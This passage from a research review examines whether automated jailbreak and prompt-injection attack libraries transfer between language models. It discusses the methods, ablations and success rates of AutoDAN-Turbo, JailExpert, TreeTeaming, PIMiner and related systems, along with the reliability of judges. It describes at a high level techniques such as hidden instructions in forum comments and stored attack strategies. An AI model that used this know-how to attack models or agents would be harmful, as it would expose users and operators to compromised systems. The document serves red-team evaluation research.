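Library entries borrowed from other models worked about as well as the target's own. With 110 requests, the difference between 94% and 91% is three requests, which is too small to be meaningful. The seven-point gap on GPT-3.5 Turbo is borderline statistically significant. Success rates on Gemini 1.5 Pro are too high to show a difference, but the number of queries can still vary. The paper reports the success rate divided by the average number of queries per request, so that average can be calculated from its figures. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the target's own entries needed fewer queries, 3.0 compared with about 3.9 for either borrowed set. On Gemini, they needed 2.0, fewer than the 2.5 for entries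 from Llama-2-7B but more than the 1.3 for entries from GPT-4 Turbo.

Wang and colleagues write that the transfer "may stem from shared security vulnerabilities", which they attribute to similar architectures or safety training. This hypothesis is reasonable, but two features of their experiment make it hard to test.

The more serious problem is where the entries come from. Llama-2-7B's "experience" is a list of the published attacks that succeeded against it. The people who devised those attacks wanted methods that work on many models, not just Llama-2-7B, and Wang and colleagues chose the four most successful methods from a public leaderboard. It is therefore hardly surprising that the attacks work on other models. To learn whether the source model contributes anything, one would have to compare its entries with a random selection from the same four methods, including attacks that failed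 on it.

In another experiment that comes close to this, Wang and colleagues started JailExpert with a limited set of entries in one condition and with records of failed attempts in another. Success rates on the same three targets stayed between 78% and 96%. If a library of failures can support these rates, JailExpert doesn't need a history of success on any particular model. Wang and colleagues credit the experience that the system gathers during the test, which points to the other difficulty, that JailExpert normally keeps learning as it attacks. If it also did so in the transfer test, it lacked experience of the target only at the beginning and had plenty by the hundredth request.

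Unlike the AutoDAN-Turbo study, the JailExpert study includes an ablation of the library. Removing the stored experience cut the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo by over 60%, far more than removing any other component. Selecting representative patterns and updating counts made a noticeable difference only when the system had few tries. However, JailExpert doesn't invent strategies; it applies stored patterns, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewords. The large drop therefore shows that JailExpert needs its library, but not how much the same entries would help an attacker that can devise its own strategies.

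### Different entries for different models

Wang and colleagues tested how JailExpert performs with limited experience by restricting its library to entries from one of the four source methods at a time. They did not run this test to study transfer between models, but it produced the paper's most informative results on that subject.

| Entries from | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
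|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 26% | 21% | 58% | 72% | 72% |
| GPTFuzzer | 42% | 37% | 87% | 52% | 89% |
| ReNeLLM | 71% | 64% | 59% | 78% | 75% |
| Jailbroken | 85% | 79% | 84% | 51% | 89% |
| All four | 97% | 91% | 96% | 96% | 100% |

The five models do not seem to share the same weakness, even though the complete library (bottom row) succeeds almost everywhere. The Jailbroken entries were the best against Llama-2-7B and the worst against GPT-4 Turbo. The CodeChameleon entries were the worst against Llama-2-7B but did nearly three times as well against GPT-4 Turbo. These differences are far too large to be chance, and they are what we would expect if a varied library exploits different flaws in different models.

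The two Llama 2 models, by contrast, have almost the same profile. The four sets of entries rank in the same order on both models, and each does 5 to 7 points worse on the larger one. This pattern is consistent with a weakness shared within a family. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro also resemble each other more than either resembles GPT-4 Turbo, even though they come from different companies.

Profiles like these do not identify a cause. A model can only comply with an encrypted request if it can decrypt it, so Llama-2-7B may have resisted CodeChameleon because it lacked that ability, not because it had better safety training. The percentages also do not show whether two models complied with the same requests. Still, comparing profiles is much more useful than reporting a single success rate for the whole library, and it takes little extra work. If transfer studies included a success rate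 for each entry on each target, readers could make the comparison themselves.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found a similar mixture in recent models, with some basic jailbreak techniques working broadly and others depending on the model and the subject of the request. It combined the techniques in two ways, by expert choice and at random, and the experts achieved higher success rates on every model. Yet on the two most susceptible models, Grok and Gemini, expert and random combinations did best on largely the same subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten pairs of model and subject. Like the AutoDAN-Turbo table, this suggests that where attacks succeed depends largely on the fragility of the target, however the attacks are chosen.

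### How judges and requests move the scores

AutoDAN-Turbo scored 36.6% on Llama-2-7B in its own paper, with Gemma-7B as the attacker, and 58% when Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline. The original test used HarmBench's 400 requests and its classifier, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. The later test used 110 requests from two other datasets, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The attacker or its settings may also have differed, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the 21-point gap.

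The scores did not all rise by the same 21 points, so comparisons between models changed too. AutoDAN-Turbo's score on Llama-3-8B rose only from 60.5% to 65%, and its score on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 83.8% to 79%. The gap between Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 Turbo was 47 points in one paper and 21 in the other. Llama-2-7B therefore looks much safer than GPT-4 Turbo in the first paper but only moderately safer in the second.

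Scores can vary widely even within one paper. Liu and colleagues give TAP's success rate on Gemini Pro as 57.4% in their main comparison and 38.8% in a wider one. TAP beat the transferred library with its original attacker only by the first figure. They also report that AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks succeeded 56.4% of the time according to HarmBench's classifier but averaged just 0.24 on StrongREJECT, which scores the quality of harmful replies from 0 to 1. Many of the successes were apparently not very useful to the person asking.

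Researchers disagree about how far to trust HarmBench's judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets and found that HarmBench's agreed with people consistently well, though a newer judge, JADES, did best. *JailMeter* (2026) is less favourable. It counts an attack as successful only if the reply shows an understanding of the harmful intent and answers completely. By that standard, HarmBench's judge found 81% of the real successes, but only 53% of the replies it flagged were real successes. The two findings are compatible, because HarmBench's judge can be better than most of its rivals and still make many mistakes on ambiguous replies, which jailbreaks tend to produce.

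The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Gautam and colleagues first gave their three judge models StrongREJECT's instructions, then wrote new instructions to judge whether the reply would enable harm. On 1,100 replies with human labels, the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful rose from 67% to 91%. The old instructions had led the judges to confuse discussing a harmful topic with helping someone act on it.

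Counting technical successes without checking whether the replies contain usable harmful content can make two models seem to share a weakness when they don't. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports attacks by a swarm of AI agents on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks technically succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-4o and 40% of the time on Claude, but the rates for usable harmful content were 46% and 0%. The Claude replies counted as technical successes were harmless reinterpretations of the request, educational material with warnings, or refusals that pointed out the jailbreak.

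A prompt that works once may not work again, either. When Gautam and colleagues sent their successful prompts to the targets again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although overall success rates were stable between runs. A single run is therefore enough to estimate a success rate, but unreliable for identifying which requests work on two models.

Library lift is less sensitive to a bad judge than the success rates themselves. If we take the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues for a judge with true and false positive rates TPR and FPR, and subtract the observed rate without the library from the rate with it, we get

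observed lift = (TPR − FPR) × true lift

The constant part of the judge's error cancels out of the lift. *JailMeter*'s figures for HarmBench's judge imply a TPR of 81% and an FPR of about 21%, so a true lift of 30 points would appear as 18, but a useless library would still show a lift of zero. The raw success rate includes the constant error, so a target that never gave a harmful answer would still score about 21% if its replies were as ambiguous as those in *JailMeter*'s dataset. The error cancels only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake in both conditions, which may not hold if the library leads the target to give longer or vaguer replies. To compare the lift on two models, a tester also needs to know how accurate the judge is on each.

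## Adaptation: stored strategies and the attacker's own skill

In the AutoDAN-Turbo experiments, Llama-3-70B was a more successful attacker than Llama-2-7B on almost every target. Both used the same 21 strategies, so the extra successes came from how the stronger model applied them. Researchers in case-based reasoning call this adaptation, which means changing an old solution to fit a new problem. An attacker model that adapts well can make a library succeed on many targets, but then it is harder to tell how much of the success is due to the library.

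### Old solutions and old reasoning

The simplest kind of adaptation replaces one part of a solution. CHEF, a program from the 1980s that planned stir-fries, could turn a recipe for beef with green beans into one for beef with broccoli by changing the vegetable. When the two cooked together, liquid from the beef made the broccoli soggy, so CHEF changed the recipe to fry them separately. That repair is a deeper kind of adaptation because it changes the order of the steps as well as the ingredients.

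Aamodt and Plaza contrast both kinds with reusing the method that produced the old solution, which Jaime Carbonell proposed in the 1980s and called derivational analogy. The system stores the reasons for each decision and works through them again for the new problem. For example, a cook who has noted that beef releases liquid can work out how to cook mushrooms or spinach without getting them wrong first.

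Attack libraries cover the full range of adaptation. Resending a stored prompt involves none. JailExpert applies a stored pattern to a new request, which is close to simple substitution. A strategy described in general terms resembles stored reasoning, but the description is often only a sentence or two long, so the attacker model has to supply the remaining steps.

How much the attacker must add depends on which entry it retrieves, and the entry most like the new problem may need the most work. Barry Smyth and Mark Keane showed this in the 1990s with Déjà Vu, a system that designed control software for industrial plants. It chose the old design it estimated its adaptation rules could alter most easily, which often wasn't the most similar one. In the detective-novel test, the closest match to a new request might be an attack on another book by the same author. If that attack depended on a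 detail of the other book's plot, a more general attack on an unrelated novel would be easier to reuse.

Michael Richter pointed out that a case-based system can keep its knowledge in several places, including the cases and the rules for adapting them, and that each can make up for gaps in the others. A system with excellent adaptation rules needs few cases, and one that can solve every problem from scratch needs none. An entry's coverage, the set of problems it can be used to solve, therefore depends partly on who or what adapts it. This matters a great deal for attack libraries, because their adapter is a language model that was probably trained on text about jailbreaks.

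### Resending attacks and rewriting them

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of fixed attacks with reusable strategies. It studies vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. One model in the system generates strategies and arranges them in a tree, with general ideas above specific ones. A second model, the attack writer, turns a strategy into a picture and a message using 11 image tools. If the target refuses, the attack writer receives the reason for the failure and revises the attack, up to five times.

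Li and colleagues developed attacks against two weaker models and then tried them on GPT-4o. In one test they reused the finished attacks unchanged, and in the other they gave the attack writer only the strategies. The models are old, so the success rates are of historical interest, but few other studies have made this comparison.

| Developed against | Fixed attacks on GPT-4o | Strategies reused on GPT-4o |
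|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 18.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o itself | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the strategies remain effective on a more robust model even when the finished attacks do not. That may be true, but the attack writer using the strategies could also respond to GPT-4o's refusals, which is a large advantage over an attack written for another model. Without a further condition in which the same writer makes the same number of attempts with no strategy, we cannot tell how much of the roughly 82% success rate the writer would have achieved unaided.

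Other results in the paper suggest that the strategies do contribute. The system normally discards attacks that depart from their assigned strategy. When Li and colleagues turned this check off, 78.8% of all attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, but only 14.6% of those the check would have discarded did, even though the same model wrote all of them. Some of the off-strategy attacks were probably botched and would have failed whatever the strategy was worth, so the difference exaggerates the strategies' value.

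Li and colleagues also replaced the tree with a flat list of strategies, as in AutoDAN-Turbo. The flat list achieved only 71.8% on GPT-4o, although the system had developed it against that model. Trees developed against two weaker models did about ten points better on GPT-4o. How the system searched for strategies appears to have mattered more than which model it searched on. This makes it harder to treat a library as a record of one model's flaws, because the borrowed strategies seem to work for reasons that aren't specific to one model.

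The attack writer's skill also mattered, at least on some targets. Replacing the original writer with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B from 76.4% to 89.8%, while using a better model to invent strategies raised it only to 80.6%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither change added more than two points, so a more skilful writer does not necessarily improve transfer to a well-defended model.

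Another test depended much less on the attacker's skill. Li and colleagues noticed that many successful attacks used distraction, and added a simple distracting element to two older sets of fixed attacks. The success rate of one set rose from 3.4% to 87.5% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 51.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other set improved by similar amounts. The same change helped against models from two companies and left little room for a clever attacker to find a separate route into each. This is better evidence of shared weaknesses than the 82%, even though the success rate on Claude is much lower.

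### PIMiner on familiar and unfamiliar models

PIMiner, the prompt-injection system in *Agent Against Agent*, built its library by attacking two OpenAI models (GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5) in turn, using 20 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The researchers then froze the library and tested it on other tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker and up to ten tries per task. The table gives the number of successes for five of the nine targets.

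| Target | Used in training? | IPIArena (21 tasks) | AgentDojo (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 17 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 16 | 26 |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 13 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 9 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1 | 1 |

Practice on a model did not make it the easiest target. PIMiner did much better against Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose family was absent from its training, than against Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which it had built up experience. It had also practised on two models from the same family as Claude Opus 4.5, yet it succeeded against Opus on only one task in each benchmark (4.8% and 3.3%). As with AutoDAN-Turbo, the target's general robustness seems to explain the success rates better than which models the library entries came from.

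The test also measured more than transfer, even though the library was frozen. PIMiner has a separate short-term memory that carries lessons from one test task to the next, including the text of attacks that have just worked on the same target. By the twentieth task, the attacker could be drawing on considerable experience with a supposedly unfamiliar model.

*Agent Against Agent* includes an ablation using two weaker attackers on four unfamiliar targets. Compared with an attacker that remembered only its tries at the current task, adding both the library and the short-term memory raised the success rate by 19.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing either kind of memory lowered the success rate, so the library contributed to the gain, but these figures don't separate its share from that of the short-term memory. The researchers left out Claude Opus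 4.5 because its rates were too low to distinguish the designs. This is sensible for choosing a design, but the ablation therefore does not cover the one target on which transfer failed.

The library's effect is easier to see in the PAIR experiment described earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker. Its success rate rose from 14% to 52%, or from 3 to 11 of the 21 tasks. A difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in 50 such experiments. However, the target was GPT-4o-mini, which was also the easiest model to attack in PIMiner's own tests on this benchmark. Five other attackers also improved, and none of them was from the Claude family that built the library, so models other than the library's author can use its entries.

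It is less certain that the stored strategies reveal anything new about the training models. The researchers write that the strategies derive from techniques others had already documented. PIMiner found them again, organised them and recorded where they worked. Some of those records do look specific to one model, such as those for a strategy whose eight successful examples all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But two broader strategies account for about 80% of all the examples. If these also account for most of the successes on unfamiliar targets, PIMiner may mainly be prompting weaker attackers to use well-known techniques.

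### What the designers supplied

Builders often put knowledge into an attack system before its library learns anything. *S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a version of the *S1-Evo* study described earlier, measured the effect of this initial knowledge. Its targets are small, fast models that an agent can use for routine decisions. They choose from a fixed list of options, such as allowing or blocking an action, and don't write any text. The attacker adds misleading text to a document that the target reads, and gets one attempt.

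| What the attacker had | DecisionRobust | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| No library, written directly | 36% | 39% |
| Hand-designed techniques only | 46% | 53% |
| Techniques and a library learned on 50 practice tasks | 71% | 65% |

Techniques that people had designed in advance accounted for more than half of the total gain on R-Judge and a little over a quarter on DecisionRobust, which tests a wider range of decisions. Comparing the full system with an attacker that starts with no techniques would attribute their contribution to the library.

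On WildGuardTest, the attacker succeeded on about half of the requests with no library at all. Changing the attacker model also affected the results about as much as changing the library would. When GLM-5.3 replaced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the attacker, the full system's success rate fell from 65% to 48% on R-Judge but rose from 71% to 77% on DecisionRobust. An attacker may be better at adapting entries for one kind of problem than for another, so a single ranking of attackers can be misleading.

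The method succeeded on 64% to 71% of tasks against three of these decision models, but on only 4% and 2% against Qwen-3.8-Flash, an ordinary model that generates text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' size, architecture or way of reaching an answer may explain the gap. If so, the three decision models may well share a weakness that comes from how they work. This pattern is better evidence of a shared weakness than success against every model would be, because the attacks fail where the proposed cause is absent.

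### One borrowed principle at a time

The *SIR* study came closest to isolating the effect of a single library entry. Its system attacks computer-use agents with instructions hidden in forum comments and starts with 11 hand-written principles. When an attack fails, another model diagnoses the failure and proposes a new principle. The researchers took two principles that came from failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, froze them, and gave them to the attacker one at a time to use against two other models. One principle concerns how an agent comes to trust a source, and the other phrasing.

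| Target | Hand-written principles | With the trust principle | With the phrasing principle | Learning from the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 16% | 14% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 18% | 12% | 28% |

Every condition allowed up to ten tries on each of the same 50 cases. Programs scored the results by checking the state of the computer afterwards, which avoided relying on a language model judge that could be misled. The design is very good, but the experiment is small. Each borrowed principle produced between two and five extra successes. The largest improvement was on Gemini, from 4 successes to 9, and even there the 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap (3% to 19% and 10% to 31%). *SIR* rightly calls this evidence exploratory.

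The two principles might also help because they suit the test cases, whichever model is being attacked. The system learned them while attacking Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 50 cases that the researchers then used for the other models. If many of those cases involve installing software, for example, advice on writing a believable comment about installation would help against any model that reads the comment.

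A second experiment gave the attacker one attempt at each of 50 new cases, with no further learning. Adding the frozen library raised the success rate from 28% to 48% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two 20-point gains are probably too large to be chance. With only one attempt per case, the attacker could not use trial and error to find what worked on a particular target, so the gains are more clearly due to the stored principles than in the first experiment. All 50 cases involved the same ordinary task, installing a software package, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

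### Storing the explanation with the attack

If a library entry records only what worked, the attacker has to guess why. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to store the reason as well. Each entry, which they call a concept, states why an attack succeeds, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would refute the explanation. This is close to Carbonell's idea of storing the reasoning behind a solution.

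Their system commits to a hypothesis before it writes the attack, so it cannot invent an explanation after seeing the result. A concept enters the final library only after at least three confirmations, and only if

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four tests are enough (4/6 = 0.67), but three in five are not (4/7 = 0.57). At least one of the confirmations must also be a successful attack. A language model decides whether the stated reason explains each result, so these confirmations are weaker evidence than an outside experimenter's would be.

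Mao and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on three benchmarks, each with three models (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). They froze the concepts and allowed one attack on each new task, with no feedback. The average success rate was 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods. One of the five was AutoDAN-Turbo's library.

Much of that lead may come from the model that discovered the concepts, which was Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the rival methods used Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues used Qwen to discover the concepts for their own method, on DeepSeek running in Claude Code, the method tied with the best rival on one benchmark and led by one point on another and eleven on the third. Its average lead over the same four rivals fell from about 12 points to 4. A skilled model can therefore improve a library both when it writes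 the entries and when it adapts them.

The attacks published with the benchmarks, sent without any discovery or rewriting, averaged 37% over the same settings, better than all five rival methods. People had written them for those particular tasks, so they needed no adaptation. Still, a tester who compared the concepts only with other automated methods would overestimate how much the concepts added to existing attacks.

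The ablations are stronger evidence that a library's contents matter. Removing the requirement for refuting evidence lowered the average success rate by 13 points. In one setting, removing the model that periodically criticised the concepts lowered the success rate during discovery only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered the rate on new tasks by 18 points. An attacker can succeed repeatedly while being wrong about why an attack works, and may discover the mistake only when applying the same idea elsewhere.

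Concepts also transferred between models, but very unevenly. On one benchmark, concepts from another model achieved an average of 88% of the success rate of the target's own concepts. DeepSeek's concepts worked better on MiniMax than MiniMax's own did (87% versus 76%). MiniMax's concepts succeeded on only 43% of tasks against Kimi, compared with 71% for Kimi's own concepts and 62% for the benchmark's published attacks. As in *TreeTeaming*, some libraries seem simply better than others, whatever model they came from.

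How much the 88% figure shows about what the models have in common depends on how well the attacker would do without any concepts. The target's own concepts averaged 77% on this benchmark, and the borrowed concepts reached 88% of that, or about 68%. If the same attacker would have scored 60% with an empty library, the target's own concepts added 17 points and the borrowed ones added 8, so less than half of the benefit transferred. If it would have scored 20%, they added 57 and 48 points, so 84% of the benefit transferred. Either is possible, because the comparison between models did not include an attacker with an empty library.

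Mao and colleagues went further than most by trying to repair the weaknesses. For each family of concepts, they wrote a patch aimed at the condition that made the attacks possible, then replayed the attacks on all three models in both agents. The average success rate fell in all seven families that occurred on the benchmark, by a mean of 36 points. This resembles the test for a shared weakness proposed earlier, in which the same kind of repair protects two models. However, the patches change the software around the model, for instance by checking authorisation before a privileged action. Such a check would protect almost any model. The result could therefore reflect a safeguard missing from the agents, without any common flaw in the models themselves.

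### Attackers that learn by training

Attackers can also carry experience to a new target through training, but recent papers disagree about how well this works. *Agent Against Agent* maintains that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often generalise poorly to new models, citing earlier work on one such method. It compares PIMiner with PISmith, which trains a separate attacker for every target. On AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded on 78% of tasks against GPT-4o-mini and 81% against GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 73% and 63% for PIMiner, which had not practised on either model. PIMiner led by 53% to 38% on GPT-5-nano, which it had practised on. The PISmith figures, which come from its own paper, show that specialised attackers can be strong. But each attacker was tested on the model it had trained on, so these figures don't show how well it would do against other models.

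OpenAI's GPT-Red, by contrast, trained against many different defenders and works on a series of models. The two claims are consistent if training on one target favors whatever works on that target, and training on a varied group favors methods that work widely. The same would apply to a library. PIMiner's strategies had to prove useful against four models before the test, so comparing them with an attacker that had trained against only one doesn't show that the library caused the difference.

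In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) leave the attacker model unchanged and train a much smaller network, with only a few thousand weights, to choose which combinations of harmful request and jailbreak tactics to give it. The system draws on about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics from the internet. In each round, the network scores 500 random combinations, picks one, and updates itself based on the judge's verdict.

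Over 10,000 rounds against Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. The learned policy succeeded 15.5% of the time when set to favour exploration and 45.0% when set to favour repeating what had worked. Two other older models showed the same pattern. The attacker and the pool of texts stayed the same, so the difference came entirely from choosing better material. Zymet and colleagues report that the policy also outperforms random choice when it is transferred to another model.

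This is evidence that a learned policy can transfer, but it may transfer for uninteresting reasons. The policy chooses the requests as well as the tactics, so it can raise its score by choosing milder requests that most models will answer. Because it learns from the judge's verdicts, it may also learn which texts the judge wrongly counts as successes, and it would keep that advantage on any model scored by the same judge. A tester could rule out both explanations by fixing the requests, so that the policy chooses only the tactics, and using a different judge for the transfer test.

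### How much a success on a new model proves

Adaptation makes attacks transfer more widely, but it also makes each transfer weaker evidence of a shared weakness. The reason is that a flexible attacker has a good chance of success even if the new model does not have the original flaw. What matters for the inference is the ratio

P(success on B | B shares the flaw) / P(success on B | B does not share it)

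A success multiplies the odds of a shared flaw by this ratio. The following invented figures illustrate how different the two kinds of test can be.

| | Resending the attack | Flexible attacker with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if B shares the flaw | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of success if it does not | 5% | 60% |
| Effect of a success on the odds | × 12 | × 1.5 |
| Effect of a failure on the odds | × 0.42 | × 0.25 |

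Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a shared flaw. If the re-sent attack works, the probability rises to 92%. If the flexible attacker succeeds, it rises only to 60%, although that attacker succeeds more often whether or not the flaw is shared.

Mao and colleagues point out that when a stored attack fails on a new target, the weakness may be absent or the attack may be a poor match. A flexible attacker has many chances to correct a poor match, so its failure is stronger evidence that the weakness is absent. PIMiner's attacker was a powerful model with ten tries per task and a library that included experience with two closely related models, yet it succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on only 2 of 51 tasks. This is fairly strong evidence that Opus 4.5 lacks the weaknesses that made the related models vulnerable, or at least that they are much harder to exploit.

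Testers can combine the two methods by first resending the original attack, then allowing small changes such as a new topic, and finally letting the attacker write freely from the strategy. If most successes on model B appear in the early stages, the entry itself is probably responsible. If they appear only at the last stage, as most of those on GPT-4o did in *TreeTeaming*, the attacker may have found a different way to break the model. At that stage it helps to check whether each successful attack still follows the strategy, which was the purpose of *TreeTeaming*'s consistency check.

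It also helps to use a weak attacker, one that seldom succeeds alone but can follow advice, because its own skill is less likely to be mistaken for the value of the library. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 11 times on GPT-4o-mini with the borrowed library and only 3 times without it. That difference is better evidence of what the entries are worth than PIMiner's higher count of 16 successes out of 21 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

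## Why separately trained models could fail in the same way

One attack might break models from different companies for three main reasons. The models may represent text in similar ways, so an input that breaks one also breaks the others. Their safety training may have covered similar cases and left similar gaps. Or they may have picked up the same flaw from shared training data or from another model's outputs. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with individual jailbreak prompts. It helps explain why an attack library might work across models, but it is not enough to predict how well any particular library will.

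### Measuring how alike two models are

The main test of the idea about representations comes from Angell and colleagues, whose distillation experiment came up earlier. They first called their study *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* and later retitled it *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The evidence for the causal claim in the second title is weaker than the evidence for the predictive claim in the first.

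Angell and colleagues studied 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models all date from 2024 and have between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests to produce 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

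An attack's strength on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest. If a model refuses eight times and its other two replies score 0.4 and 0.9, the strength is 0.13 and the success is 0.9. Large gaps like this are common because models answer inconsistently. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores spanned the whole range from 0 to 1.

To compare two models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, which one can treat as a point in space. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose points lay nearest and drew a link to each. Two models are similar if they produce the same links:

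similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

With only four prompts and one link from each, the result might look like this.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Sonnet | Limerick | Limerick |
| Limerick | Sonnet | Soup recipe |

Three links appear in both models, and the limerick has a different link in each. That makes five distinct links, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, not on the distances between them, so it works for models of different sizes. In the real experiment, two models that placed prompts at random would score about 0.005. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which corresponds to agreement on about 67 of every 100 neighbours.

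### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues then measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicts its success on another. Suppose we pick one prompt that succeeded on the second model and one that failed. Their transfer score is the probability that the successful prompt was the stronger of the two on the first model. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They calculated the score for all 380 ordered pairs of models, then averaged the two directions for each of the 190 distinct pairs.

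No highly similar pair had a low transfer score, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones. In this sample, high similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests why dissimilar models might be vulnerable to the same attacks. It distinguishes attacks on the input, such as the wording of a prompt, from attacks that directly alter a model's internal representations. The internal attacks succeeded on the language models they targeted but did not transfer to others. Input attacks can transfer more easily because every model receives the same text. Attack libraries contain input attacks, so their entries can work on two models whose internal representations have little in common.

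Similarity also may not be enough for attacks to transfer. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said that similarity might reflect some other cause. Models from the same family tend to be more similar, but they probably also share more of their training. An audience member suggested a Llama model before and after refusal training as a counterexample. The two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically, but most attacks that work on the first would fail on the second because only the second would refuse harmful requests. Angell accepted that such cases could exist. The models in the study had all been through safety training, so the finding may hold only for models with roughly comparable safeguards.

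The transfer score is limited because it measures ranking, not the number of attacks that transfer. If 1,000 prompts break model A and only ten break model B, the score from A to B is a perfect 1 as long as those ten were the strongest on A. The score also rises if some prompts are better than others in general. A fluent role-play request may break most models while a garbled one breaks none, and this alone would make the rankings on any two models agree.

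Among the models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose more steadily with similarity. Angell and colleagues connect this to the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical picture of the world. If that is right, shared weaknesses should become more common as models improve, and a library that works on today's models would have a good chance of working on future ones. But only six of the 20 models were this large, giving 15 pairs, four of them within a family. The researchers also used the layer of each model whose representations best predicted transfer, which tends to make the relationship look stronger than it is.

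### Making two models more alike

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have many causes, since pairs of models also differ in size, training data and safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity directly. They trained a student model from one family on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals, because training on harmless answers alone would have destroyed its safeguards. They never gave the teacher a harmful request. Each student is compared with itself before and after training, so differences between families cannot explain a change in transfer.

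The experiment used three pairs of models, training one model in each pair (the student) on answers from the other (the teacher). Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen-2.5 14B was trained on answers from Gemma-2 27B. This means the share of neighbours the two models had in common rose from about 44% to 59%. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. After training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs.

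The prompts and the teacher stayed the same, so each prompt was as effective against the teacher after the student's training as before. The average could rise only because a different set of prompts now worked on the student. Part of the rise seems to have come from the student losing weaknesses that the teacher did not have. Angell described a persona attack that originally scored almost 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B but usually failed on its teacher, Llama-3.1 8B. After the harmless training, the student mostly refused it too. Losing such weaknesses made the student's remaining failures a better guide to the teacher's, even if the student had picked up no new flaw.

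A second test avoids this problem. The researchers had a program optimise new attacks against each student, once before the harmless training and once after. The attacks developed after the training worked better on the teachers. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair, but almost 50% and more for the larger ones. Here the attacks themselves had changed, so a student that resembled its teacher did help produce attacks that broke the teacher.

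Neither test proves that similar representations caused the better transfer. The training also changed the student's style and probably its abilities. When someone at the talk asked whether the student's new robustness came from that particular teacher or was a side effect of fine-tuning, Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help settle this. If similarity explains the better transfer, attacks on that student should transfer better to the third model, but not to the original teacher.

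### Predicting vulnerability from behaviour

Measuring internal representations requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of many commercial models keep private. Helm and colleagues used only the models' replies, so their 82 models could include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They turned the replies into vectors with a separate program and placed models with similar replies close together on an eight-dimensional map, which they call the behavioural geometry of the models. They then predict a new model's attack success rate from its position on the map and the known rates of the other models.

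One test measured how well the method identified the most vulnerable quarter of the models. Helm and colleagues used a measure on which random guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect identification 1. With 50 prompts, the map alone scored 0.87, and a combination of the map and the model's own results on those prompts scored 0.94. The combination gave the direct results 84% of the weight on average, so the 0.94 depended more on attacking the model than on its resemblance to others. The map was more useful when prompts were scarce. With five prompts, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the direct results.

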